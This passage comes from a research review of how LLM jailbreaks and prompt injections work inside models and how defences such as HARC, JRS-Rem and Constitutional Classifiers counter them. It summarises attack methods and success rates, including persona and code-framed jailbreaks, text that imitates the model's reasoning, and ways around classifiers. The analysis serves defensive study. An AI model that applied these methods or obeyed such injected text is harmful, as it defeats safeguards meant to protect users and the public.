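A single direction also does not fully explain refusal. With the direction suppressed, Llama-2 7B gave forbidden answers to 79.9% of requests in the HarmBench test set without a system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its default system prompt, which contains safety instructions. For Llama-2 70B, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The system prompt made little difference to Qwen 7B, whose default prompt is much shorter. Further tests suggested that the prompts' wording did not fully explain the difference between the Llama-2 and Qwen models. Llama-2 could apparently still refuse by following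 written instructions after losing much of its trained refusal.

Intervening on a direction proves that it can control refusal, but not that jailbreak prompts work by changing it. Arditi and colleagues also provided some evidence that jailbreaks work this way, finding that GCG-style nonsense strings suppress the refusal direction.

In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the link more directly in models that take images as well as text. These models sometimes refuse a harmful request in text alone but answer it when an image is added. Even a blank image raised the attack success rate of one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, by 28.13% on a test set called HADES. Because the text of the request stays the same, the researchers could attribute any change in the representation to the image.

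One study compared how three models with 7 to 19 billion weights internally represented harmless requests, refused harmful requests and successful jailbreaks. In LLaVA, the main axis of variation separated the harmless requests from both harmful groups, and a second axis separated refusals from jailbreaks. The jailbreaks had therefore moved away from the refusals without joining the harmless requests.

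Wei, Li and colleagues then defined a jailbreak direction d, which leads from the average refused request to the average jailbreak. They measured how much of an image's effect lay along it:

s = (Δh · d) / |Δh|

Δh is the representation with the image minus the representation without it, and |Δh| is the size of that change. The direction d has length 1, so s is 1 if the whole change is along the jailbreak direction and 0 if none of it is. Jailbreaks typically scored above 0.3 and harmless requests below 0.1. The difference between jailbreaks and refusals is partly due to how d is defined, but a direction calculated from HADES also distinguished them in other test sets. Adding noise to the images made the harmful content harder to see and lowered both s and the attack success rate.

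Pushing refused requests along the jailbreak direction turned between 67.7% and 80.1% of them into jailbreaks. The researchers built a defence, JRS-Rem, which removes the part of the image's effect along d whenever s exceeds 0.2. For HADES requests paired with a related picture and a printed harmful keyword, it reduced the success rate of attacks on LLaVA from 84.9% to 12.4%. On RedTeam2K, another test set, the rate fell from 49.8% to 21.9%. LLaVA's score on a test of ordinary image tasks fell only from 32.1 to 31.6.

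Removing part of the change that an attack had produced restored many of the refusals, which is stronger evidence about jailbreaks than showing only that refusal can be controlled. The defence does not work for text-only jailbreaks, because it needs a version of the request without the image for comparison.

### A flat boundary, a closed region or several directions

The simplest boundary is flat. The model refuses when w · h exceeds t, where h is the representation, w is the refusal direction and t is a threshold. Every representation on one side of the boundary is in the refusal region, however far it is from the boundary.

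Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, argued that the refusal boundary encloses a region on all sides rather than dividing the space in two. They analysed how Vicuna-7B represented 32,507 harmless, harmful and jailbreak prompts, with the jailbreak prompts drawn from seven attacks. Harmful and harmless prompts overlapped in most layers, while jailbreak prompts formed separate groups outside the harmful region. The jailbreak prompts shifted most in the early and middle layers.

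They blamed earlier disagreements on small samples. When they repeated one analysis with 100 prompts of each type, the harmful and harmless prompts looked easy to separate with a straight line, but with 5,000 of each they did not. The criticism is reasonable because in a space of 4,096 dimensions, typical of a 7B model, a flat boundary can separate almost any 200 points, however they are labeled. Separating a small sample means little unless the boundary also works on new requests, which is why He and colleagues tested their probes on requests left out of training.

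Gao and colleagues' evidence for overlap has a similar weakness. They judged it from two-dimensional plots, and two groups that overlap in a plot may be far apart in dimensions it leaves out. They also used a model that had received no additional safety training. The choice of model may partly explain why Lin and colleagues instead found clear separation in Llama-2.

To test for a closed region, Gao and colleagues moved the representations of harmful requests in random directions. If the boundary is flat, about half of all directions lead further into the refusal region, so even very large random shifts should leave about half of the requests inside it. If the region is closed, a large enough shift in any direction leads out. They called the point where the defence success rate, or DSR, falls fastest the "most vulnerable distance":

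MVD = the value of r at which d(DSR)/dr is lowest

Here r is the size of the shift, and DSR is the share of harmful requests that the model still resists. DSR began above 99% and fell as r grew. At the first layer, the sharpest drop came when r was between about 10 and 20, and in deeper layers it came at larger values of r. But a large random shift can also disrupt the model's processing in general, and the model may then fail to refuse a request because it can no longer interpret it. The sharp drop is therefore only suggestive evidence of a closed boundary.

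Their defence, Activation Boundary Defense, keeps the numbers in a representation within a normal range. At selected layers, it replaces a number x with

x′ = α · tanh(β(x − μ)) + μ

where μ is an average taken from harmful requests, and α and β set how strongly the formula acts. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so x′ always stays within α of μ. With invented settings of α = 2, β = 0.5 and μ = 0, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.49, but a value of 6 becomes 1.99.

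Gao and colleagues report that the defence stopped more than 98% of attacks on average and affected general ability by less than 2%. The results varied greatly by model. On Llama-2 7B, it stopped 92% to 100% of attempts across four types of attack, but the undefended model already stopped 50% to 98%. On Vicuna-7B, it stopped 100% of GCG attacks, 76% of PAIR attacks, 58% of layered-story attacks and 44% of AutoDAN attacks. A rival defence, Intention Analysis, stopped all four types on both models, but on Vicuna it nearly doubled the response time and lowered the quality of ordinary answers.

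These results are useful evidence about the defence, but they do not establish the boundary's shape, because limiting extreme values could also stop a representation from crossing a flat boundary.

Other researchers have questioned whether a single direction is enough. Wollschläger and colleagues argued in 2025 that refusal involves "concept cones", according to the summary in *Minionese* (2026). A cone of this kind contains every combination

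a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ

in which v₁ to vₖ are fixed directions and none of the amounts a₁ to aₖ is negative. With two directions, the cone is a wedge. Any direction inside the wedge can produce refusal, so there are infinitely many refusal directions. A researcher who measures only one of them could conclude that a jailbreak had removed the refusal signal when part of it remained.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) supports a view between refusal having a single direction and having many independent ones. It compared 11 categories of refusal, including those based on safety, the model's lack of ability, and the vagueness of the request. Each category had its own direction, and the safety-related ones resembled one another more than the rest. But strengthening any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless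 ones. The paper attributes this to a shared core of refusal features, with further features that affect the style of each refusal.

This is the best-supported account of the three. It explains why one direction had such a strong effect in 13 models and why suppressing one component can leave others in place.

### Whether the model misses the harm or recognises it and complies

In these studies, a model "recognises" harm when its representation of a request resembles those of harmful requests. This doesn't imply that the model is aware of anything. Many early experiments could not separate recognition, even in this limited sense, from refusal, because the harmful requests in them were also the ones the model refused.

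Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by looking at two tokens in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B. One was the last token of the user's request. The other was the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's closing markers. At each token they calculated

score = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₂)

where μ₁ is the average representation of refused harmful requests and μ₂ is the average for answered harmless ones. The function cos, cosine similarity, is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A positive score means that h is closer to the refused harmful requests.

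The useful cases were harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, the former mostly resembled other harmful requests, and the latter mostly resembled other harmless ones. At the end of the template, requests instead grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. The models also refused less often when the closing markers were missing, with Llama-3's refusal rate on AdvBench falling from 96.0% to 58.9%.

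Zhao and colleagues then tested for causal effects by strengthening a harmfulness direction, found at the first token, and a refusal direction, found at the second. Strengthening either one could make a model refuse harmless requests, so they could not distinguish the two by refusals alone. They therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, telling it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. For harmless requests, strengthening the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

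This suggests another reading of Gemma's refusal to discuss yoga. The model may have started refusing first and then cited a danger that fitted the refusal, without changing its judgement about yoga.

The experiment also shows that some of the earlier evidence is circular. If the last token of the template mainly encodes whether the model will refuse, successful jailbreaks will resemble harmless requests there because the model is about to answer both. The resemblance does not prove that the model mistook the jailbreak for a harmless request.

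Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks using nonsense strings or ready-made templates generally suppressed the refusal signal, but in some cases the harm signal remained strong. Persuasive rewriting sometimes reduced the harm signal too, so that the request resembled a harmless one.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They derived the harm and refusal directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, then compared three attacks from different families. They also measured the harm and refusal signals during the first 32 tokens of the answer. The table gives their results for Llama.

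| Attack | Method | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Gives the model a persona | Present | Suppressed | Both strong |
| PAIR | Rewrites the request | Suppressed | Present | Both strong |
| CodeAttack | Presents the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both weaker |

DAN fits competing objectives, since the harm signal remains but does not lead to refusal. CodeAttack fits mismatched generalization, since neither the harm signal nor the refusal signal responds normally to the unfamiliar form.

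The results for PAIR are harder to explain, because the model should refuse if the refusal signal is present before the answer. He et al. found something similar in Llama-2 7B, where a refusal was still the most likely way for the response to begin for some PAIR prompts. Perhaps the signal is too weak, or some other part of the model outweighs it. The strength of one refusal direction does not fully predict what the model will do.

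The attack families were also less distinct in Qwen. DAN and PAIR prompts produced moderate to high readings on both signals, and only CodeAttack prompts looked harmless on both. The table does not necessarily describe how each attack works on every model.

Perhaps Chua and colleagues' most important finding is that the harm signal returns during the answer. With PAIR, Llama-3.1's harm signal was weak when it read the request but strong once it was writing the harmful answer. The refusal signal was also strong by then, but the model usually kept answering. This is consistent with the finding that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer.

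In the image study, Wei, Li and colleagues found that many jailbroken answers included warnings about danger or illegality, which also suggests that models can recognise harm without refusing. They noted that earlier studies, which concluded that images stop models from recognising harm, had removed the harmful words from the text and relied on the picture to convey them. Models may well fail to recognise harm in that case but recognise it when the text is explicit. The warnings are weaker evidence than the measurements, since the researchers identified them by keywords and a model can produce a standard warning automatically.

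These studies suggest that no single answer fits all jailbreaks. Models often detect the harm in a request and still comply, especially when an attack uses a persona or adds an image to an openly harmful request. When an attack rewrites or disguises the request, models are more likely to miss the harm at first and detect it later.

### Defences that use the harm signal

If a model has an internal signal that a request is harmful but doesn't refuse it, a developer can use that signal to detect the request. Zhao and colleagues' Latent Guard does this by flagging any request whose average harm score across the layers is positive. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify unsafe requests, on jailbreaks that had succeeded. Of the jailbreaks that used persuasive rewriting, Latent Guard detected 41.6% on Llama-2, 65.0% on Llama-3 and 75.0% on Qwen2, while Llama Guard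 detected 0%, 6.8% and 17.8%. Of those that used jailbreak templates on Qwen2, Latent Guard detected 53.5% and Llama Guard 91.4%.

Training models on up to 400 examples of answers to harmful requests made them comply much more often but barely changed their harm scores. A guard based on the harm signal could therefore keep working after the model's own refusals fail.

Chua and colleagues tried to repair the refusals themselves. Their method, HARC, trains a model so that its harm and refusal signals appear together. For a harmful prompt, the main part of the training penalty is

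max(0, m − p₁) + max(0, m − p₂)

where p₁ is the strength of the harm signal, p₂ is the strength of the refusal signal, and m is the minimum strength the researchers want for each. Suppose that m is 0.5 and a persona prompt produces a harm signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of −0.1. The harm signal adds nothing to the penalty, but the refusal signal adds 0.6, so training pushes it up. On harmless prompts, the penalty applies to any positive signal. HARC uses the same kind of penalty during the answer, and also trains on explicit refusals while limiting changes to harmless answers.

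The next table compares HARC with other methods. Attack success is averaged over four attacks. Over-refusal is the refusal rate on harmless prompts from XSTest. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. RepBend is an earlier method that changes representations of harmful requests.

| Version | Llama-3.1 8B: attack success | Llama-3.1 8B: over-refusal | Qwen2.5 7B: attack success | Qwen2.5 7B: over-refusal |
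|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Trained on example refusals | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 100% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |
| HARC and DPO | 1.5% | 10.0% | 26.0% | 5.7% |

Training on example refusals alone, using the same data as HARC, accounts for much of the improvement against attacks. HARC's clearest advantage is that it lowered attack success while also reducing over-refusal on XSTest, so it did not simply make the models more cautious. On CoCoNot, a second test of over-refusal, HARC did better than the original Qwen model but slightly worse than the original Llama.

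HARC was least effective against CodeAttack, whose success rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0% on Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% on Qwen. This fits the measurements, because HARC strengthens an existing harm signal and CodeAttack prompts produce very little of one. Ordinary training on refusals made both models more vulnerable to CodeAttack. On Llama-3.1 70B, HARC reduced CodeAttack's success rate from 68.8% to 24.2% and kept the success rates of the other three attacks below 1%.

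Chua and colleagues did not test HARC against attackers who knew about it and designed prompts to defeat it. They found that someone with access to the weights could undo the training with about 160 harmful examples.

### How far the findings extend

All of these studies required reading or changing a model's internal states, so outsiders could do them only on open models. Most of the models had between 7 and 19 billion weights. Arditi and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion weights, and Chua and colleagues repeated some of their own experiments on two models of about that size, but none of the studies included the leading commercial systems. The similarities across model families make it plausible that commercial models also have separate signals for harm and refusal. They are much weaker evidence about which attacks suppress which signal, because Llama and Qwen already differ on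 this at 7 to 8 billion weights.

The studies also lack a standard way to measure a refusal signal. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones, while *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares requests that a model refused with requests it did not. That paper measures the signal at the last prompt token in Qwen3 8B, but four tokens earlier in Llama-3.1 8B. Harm and refusal are easiest to detect at different tokens, so the choice of token can affect whether a jailbreak seems to hide the harm or only to prevent the refusal.

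Most of the measurements come from single requests, just before the answer begins, so they provide little evidence about long conversations or models that reason before answering. Chua and colleagues took a step towards studying these cases by measuring during the answer, but they covered only its first 32 tokens.

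## Whether overriding a system prompt exploits the same weakness

A model's internal harm and refusal signals concern requests that it learned to refuse. When a customer gets a bookshop's assistant to discuss football, the request is harmless, but the assistant disobeys the shop's instruction. Researchers disagree about whether such an override exploits the same weakness as a jailbreak.

On the view that these are separate weaknesses, a jailbreak works because the model misjudges what someone is asking for, and an override works because it misjudges who has the authority to ask. A model could be good at one judgement and bad at the other.

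On the common-cause view, the model learned both distinctions from examples, and both are sensitive to style and context, which an attacker can change. Training may have produced two similar flaws, or a single mechanism in the model may fail in both attacks. If it is a single mechanism, repairing it would help against both.

Some papers start from the view that the two attacks have a common cause. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, describe both as failures of the instruction hierarchy, which ranks a developer's instructions above a user's. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) counts a jailbreak as a hierarchy failure if it leads to behaviour that conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. A jailbreak of a model with no system prompt doesn't meet this condition, because the conversation contains no higher-priority instruction.

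A trained refusal is in the model's weights and has no role label for the model to misread. Jailbreaking and overriding a system prompt can both be called hierarchy failures if safety training is treated as the highest-ranking instruction, but that doesn't establish that they have the same cause.

### Training models to rank instructions

OpenAI researchers proposed the hierarchy in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared a language model to an operating system that gives every program full access to the machine, known as kernel mode. Operating systems can avoid this by giving programs different privileges, and the researchers wanted models to similarly defer to the more privileged instruction. They ranked system messages first, then user messages, then tool outputs. They trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between these levels, using example answers and then RLHF. According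 to Zeng's *Who is In Charge?* (2025), this training made the model follow the ranking more often and resist more injections, but a later study found that open models without such training often ignored the ranking.

*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to work out how their instructions relate before they answer. Claude 4 Sonnet rewrote half of the training set's user prompts to conflict with the system prompt. The other half had no conflict, so a model could not get its rewards by always ignoring the user.

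OpenAI's ranking now has a fourth level, for developers, between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it by narrowing down the acceptable replies one role at a time:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

B₀ contains every possible reply. Cᵢ contains the replies that satisfy the instructions of the i-th highest role, and Bᵢ contains the replies that are still acceptable after that role. Suppose the system prompt requires English. If the user asks for a short answer, the acceptable replies are the short English ones. If the user asks for French instead, no reply satisfies both instructions, so the model should ignore the user's request and answer in English.

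Under this formula, the common-cause view has a gap. If no message forbids giving instructions for making a weapon, those instructions remain among the acceptable replies, and a model that gives them has not violated the hierarchy. This jailbreak would count as a hierarchy failure only if the system prompt included a safety policy or B₀ excluded forbidden replies from the start.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, on simple high-priority instructions such as keeping a PIN secret or replying in a set format. A second model, which had no safety guardrails, wrote conflicting messages from a lower-priority role, tested them on GPT-5 Mini during training, and revised them. A short program checked each reply. The researchers left out jailbreaks because a program cannot grade them objectively. They included harmless requests that only looked forbidden, so that needless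 refusals would lower the reward.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Following the ranking, average of 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Attacks resisted in OpenAI's internal injection test | 44% | 100% |
| Unsafe behaviour, with a safety policy in the system prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary chats in which a judge preferred the model to OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

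The drop in unsafe behaviour is good evidence that hierarchy training makes a model follow a written safety rule more reliably. It leaves open whether the training also strengthens trained refusals, as would be expected if the two weaknesses had a common cause. The model had practised on conflicts over PINs and formats, and the policy in the system prompt turned every unsafe request into the same kind of conflict, between a user and a higher-ranking instruction. Guo and colleagues suggest the same explanation. The test also used difficult conversations typical of ChatGPT and was not designed to measure resistance to jailbreaks.

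The perfect score on injections came from a fixed set of attacks. When OpenAI trained an attacking model against the finished version, using the same kinds of task as in the original training, the attacker's success rate gradually rose.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues suggest that the internal mechanisms for ranking instructions and refusing requests may overlap, because efforts to strengthen the hierarchy often make models refuse more. Guo and colleagues' results allow a simpler explanation. Refusing is an easy way to avoid following the wrong instruction, so a model can learn to refuse more even if the two mechanisms are unrelated. When they removed the tasks that penalised needless refusals, the trained model's helpfulness on safety tests was 61.3% instead of 77.3%.

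Two later papers change the penalties or the conflicts used in training. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and gives the heaviest penalties to the most serious violations, such as a tool output overriding the platform's safety rules. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) trains models to treat a high-priority instruction as a function and a low-priority one as data for the function to process. It reports that training on artificial conflicts improves adherence to the hierarchy in realistic use, even if the conflicts look nothing like ordinary requests.

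### The role confusion study

Ye and colleagues provide the best evidence for a common cause. Their probes estimate which role a model assigns to a passage. In four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, the probes gave text in the style of a user an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text, even when the researchers put it inside tool markers.

They tested how this affected refusals in six OpenAI models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three versions of GPT-5. The models received 313 harmful requests, along with text that imitated a model's private reasoning. On average, the attack succeeded 61% of the time. When they changed the style of that text but kept its argument, the rate fell to 10%. The quality of the argument mattered much less, since absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%.

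This result concerns trained refusals. In separate experiments, Ye and colleagues tested instructions from outside text, using an agent that summarised web pages, and conflicts between system and user instructions. They used gpt-oss-20b to examine how the assigned role related to the outcome in all three cases:

| Test | What the attack had to overcome | What the probes measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
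| 626 attempts with harmful requests | A trained refusal | Whether the added text registered as the model's own reasoning | Success rose from 9% in the lowest-scoring group to 90% in the highest |
| 1,000 attempts through web pages | The user's authority over the agent | Whether the injected command registered as user text | Success rose from 2% to 70% |
| 160 conflicts between system and user | The system prompt's authority | How strongly the text registered as system text relative to user text | The measure predicted overrides with a score of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect |

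One family of measurements therefore helps to predict all three kinds of failure. The evidence is strongest for the web pages because the command was always the same, and the probability that it was user text predicted success even after the researchers accounted for the role stated for it in the surrounding text.

The evidence on refusals is less conclusive. The 626 attempts combined original and restyled texts, and the two groups differed in success rate as well as style. If restyling affected refusal other than by changing the role the model perceived, the probe could still appear to predict success. The probes measured roles but not harm or refusal, so they cannot rule this out. The score for overrides is better than the 0.59 that the researchers got from text length alone, but it leaves many outcomes unexplained.

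Ye and colleagues also considered only jailbreaks that imitate a more privileged role, which limits the conclusion. They acknowledge that jailbreaking is a broader category. For example, a harmful request can be reworded as a technical exercise without imitating another role. They suspect that other attacks exploit role confusion too, but list this as an open question.

Some of their results suggest that the weaknesses are separate. The six models gave forbidden answers to at most 4% of plain harmful requests and standard jailbreaks, but imitating reasoning worked between 17% and more than 80% of the time, depending on the model. The models were good at refusing harmful requests but poor at identifying where a passage came from. The comparison is imperfect because the figures for standard jailbreaks came from OpenAI's own reports.

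Willison (2026), who insists on distinguishing jailbreaking from prompt injection, wrote that the findings led to "some very concerning jailbreaks", although the paper's title refers to prompt injection. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the attack defeats a trained refusal by getting the model to misjudge who wrote a passage. This attack exploits both weaknesses, but other jailbreaks may not need the confusion about roles.

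The 61% figure is also out of date for the leading commercial models, which now mostly resist the attack, Ye and colleagues report in a June 2026 account of the work. The researchers think these models have learned to treat text that resembles their own reasoning as suspect, but still do not identify roles correctly. If so, the developers have blocked one attack without fixing its cause.

### Overrides that involve no harmful request

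Researchers can study authority separately from harmfulness by using conflicts between harmless instructions. Balp-Straffon and colleagues gave eight models 41 such conflicts, mostly about format, language and style. For example, the system prompt might require a bulleted list and the user a numbered one. The models followed the system prompt in 10% to 96% of conflicts, depending on the model. Every model followed at least 94% of the same instructions when nothing conflicted, so an inability to follow them does not explain the difference.

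The researchers also put both instructions in the user's message and measured how much the system label mattered:

system authority delta = S − U

S is the share of conflicts in which the model follows the instruction in the system prompt, and U is the share in which it follows the same instruction when both conflicting instructions are in the user's message. A score of zero means that the label makes no difference. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored +0.45, and Llama-3.1 8B scored −0.29.

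Role confusion alone does not easily explain the negative score. If Llama could not tell system text from user text, moving an instruction into the system prompt should have made little difference, but it made Llama less likely to follow the instruction. Perhaps Llama distinguishes the roles and still favours the user, although the instruction's position in the sequence could also have an effect. An override may therefore happen because a model misjudges the source of an instruction, or because it identifies the source but fails to defer to it. Similarly, a jailbreak may work because a model misses the harm in a request, or because it detects the harm and answers anyway.

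Balp-Straffon and colleagues also used probes to predict which instruction Llama would follow. The best probe was right 97% of the time, compared with 80% for a prediction based only on the kind of conflict and the prompts' wording. Changing Llama's representations along one direction raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0% on four kinds of conflict. This is evidence that an internal signal affects which instruction Llama follows, but it doesn't show that the same signal controls refusals. The researchers say that conflicts involving safety remain untested.

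Their test did include one jailbreaking technique. When the user's instruction was written in a style the researchers labelled "jailbreak", the two Llama models followed the system prompt at most 2% of the time. Three models that gave more weight to the system label showed no comparable drop. So the wording of a jailbreak can help override a harmless rule, as the common-cause view predicts. But Llama-3.1 8B already followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts, so its compliance could not fall much further.

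Zeng found that authority may work through more than one mechanism. He compared system–user conflicts in Llama-3.1 8B with conflicts inside a user's message, where one instruction supposedly had the backing of a chief executive, a scientific journal or a majority of professionals. The system instruction had more influence than the user's on the first token of the reply in only 6.5% of system–user conflicts. In the conflicts involving a majority, the instruction with majority backing had more influence in 71.0%.

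This fits the idea that models respond to context more than to role labels. However, the directions for the three social cues resembled one another but differed from those that predicted Llama's choice in system–user conflicts. If Llama handles two kinds of authority differently, a single mechanism for both authority and harmfulness seems less likely, though Zeng did not test refusals.

### Whether an injection changes the harm signal

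If the same mechanism failed in both attacks, a successful injection might weaken the harm or refusal signal even when the injected instruction was harmless. There seems to be no published test of this. The closest is *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026), which examined a direction in Qwen3 8B that detects injections. The direction flagged 98% of harmless instructions framed like an attack, nearly as many as malicious ones, but never flagged a long harmless story. It therefore mainly indicates that someone has inserted an instruction, whether or not that instruction is harmful.

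The researchers could also use layers 20 to 32 of Qwen3 to separate malicious goals from harmless ones when the framing was held constant, with an average score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.89 when the harmless goals also involved actions outside the conversation. Qwen3 seems able to represent the presence of an injected instruction and the harmfulness of its goal as partly separate facts. This favours the view that jailbreaking and prompt injection exploit separate weaknesses, but the test did not show what happens to either signal when an injection succeeds.

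*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) gives indirect support for the same conclusion. In a Qwen model and a Llama model, the directions for harmful content and unsafe tool use were nearly unrelated through most layers, and each direction was stable enough to compare meaningfully. The support is indirect because unsafe tool use is not the same as injection, since a user can also ask for an unsafe action directly. The result suggests that a model may use several signals even to judge what someone is asking for.

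### An experiment that would decide

*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested both attacks on open models and found that structured jailbreaks still worked on several, particularly the less thoroughly aligned ones. Such tests are useful, but they aren't enough to show whether the attacks exploit the same weakness, because a model trained well in general might resist both even if the weaknesses were unrelated.

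A difference between the two abilities within one model is more informative. In Edelman and colleagues' test of malicious tasks, GPT-5.4 apparently refused many but treated those from the user and those from a tool much the same. This again suggests that the weaknesses are separate, although the tool's text imitated a user.

To settle the question, researchers would need to change one ability and see whether the other changed too. They could start with harmful requests that a model refuses without a system prompt, and harmless requests that only a system prompt forbids. They would try the same reframings on both sets and place harmless instructions in outside text as a third test. For each attempt, they would record the role signal and the separate harm and refusal signals that Zhao and colleagues identified. Then they would make the following changes one at a time:

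| Change | If the weaknesses are separate | If one mechanism fails in both |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the role that the model assigns to the attacker's text | Fewer overrides and injections, but as many jailbreaks | Fewer of all three |
| Train only on harmless conflicts between instructions | Fewer overrides, but as many jailbreaks without a system prompt | Fewer of both |
| Train only on refusing harmful requests | Fewer jailbreaks, but as many harmless overrides | Fewer of both |

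The researchers would also have to check for over-refusal, because a model that refused everything would appear to have overcome both weaknesses. In the override tests, they could use formatting rules and count a refusal as a failure. They should also report jailbreaks that imitate a trusted role separately from those that only reword the request. On the present evidence, correcting the role signal would probably reduce jailbreaks that imitate a role and have much less effect on the rest.

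OpenAI could run part of this experiment with the version of GPT-5 Mini that Guo and colleagues have already trained. It would need to compare that model with the original on a set of jailbreaks, with no safety policy in the system prompt.

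## Whether the same defences work against both

The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injections matters in practice mainly if they need different defences. In that case, a company that confuses the two may protect itself against the wrong one, as Willison warned.

Most defences against jailbreaks are meant to identify harmful requests or answers more accurately, while most defences against injection are meant to prevent untrusted text from controlling what an application does.

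### Refusal training and reasoning about rules

Refusal training changes the model's weights, so it adds no computation to each answer, but on its own it can leave a model vulnerable. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with safety training as its only protection. The model refused only 14% of thousands of automatically generated jailbreaks aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. The test favoured the attacker, because the researchers had already discarded prompts that failed on a model with no safety training.

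More refusal training can help, but it can also increase over-refusal, as it did in Chua and colleagues' experiments.

Another approach is to train a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Xu and colleagues tried 13 jailbreak attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini, which was trained this way, had the lowest average attack success rate, at 16.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 23.2% and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 23.6%. (The paper's text gives about 17% for both o1-mini and Claude, but its results table does not support that figure for Claude.) Newer models were not always safer, since Qwen3-235B, released in 2025, averaged 61.8%.

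Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning about rules, outside testing and several layers of protection helped o1-mini resist attacks. This is a hypothesis, because they did not compare the same model with and without the reasoning. Success rates also varied widely between attacks, which the average does not show. One automated attack succeeded at least 91% of the time on six of the ten models and never on o1-mini. Another, which hides the request inside an ordinary-looking task, succeeded on o1-mini 68.5% of the time. Reasoning also takes time and computation on every request, because the model has to generate it before the user gets an answer.

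### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that run alongside the model. They start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted categories, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes example requests and answers for each category. The researchers then vary the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques.

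Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers on these examples. One checks the user's input. The other checks the answer after every token, so the user can start reading before the answer is complete. This second classifier stops the answer as soon as the predicted harmfulness passes a threshold.

Researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of the attacks in their 113 reports got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. One attack had seemed to succeed, but it relied on a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had been triggered.

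But the prototype was too cautious for real use and would have refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. An improved version raised refusals there by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It cut the success rate of the automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. Participants in the bounty programme had attacked only the prototype, so the evidence for the usable version came from automated tests. Wrongful refusals rose more for chemistry questions than for traffic in general.

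Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different combinations of defences. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without safety training, 14% with safety training, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The first figure is low probably because many participants had changed the meaning of the question to get past the classifiers. The comparison may understate the value of safety training, since the participants were writing prompts for a model that already had it.

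In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter the parts of a request through a longer text, where the input classifier might miss them. They could also ask for an answer in coded language that the output classifier could not interpret without seeing the question. The researchers therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

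This took more compute, so the final system starts with a probe that needs little extra compute because it reads representations the protected model has already computed. The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The next table compares four versions. A serious jailbreak is one that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

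| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

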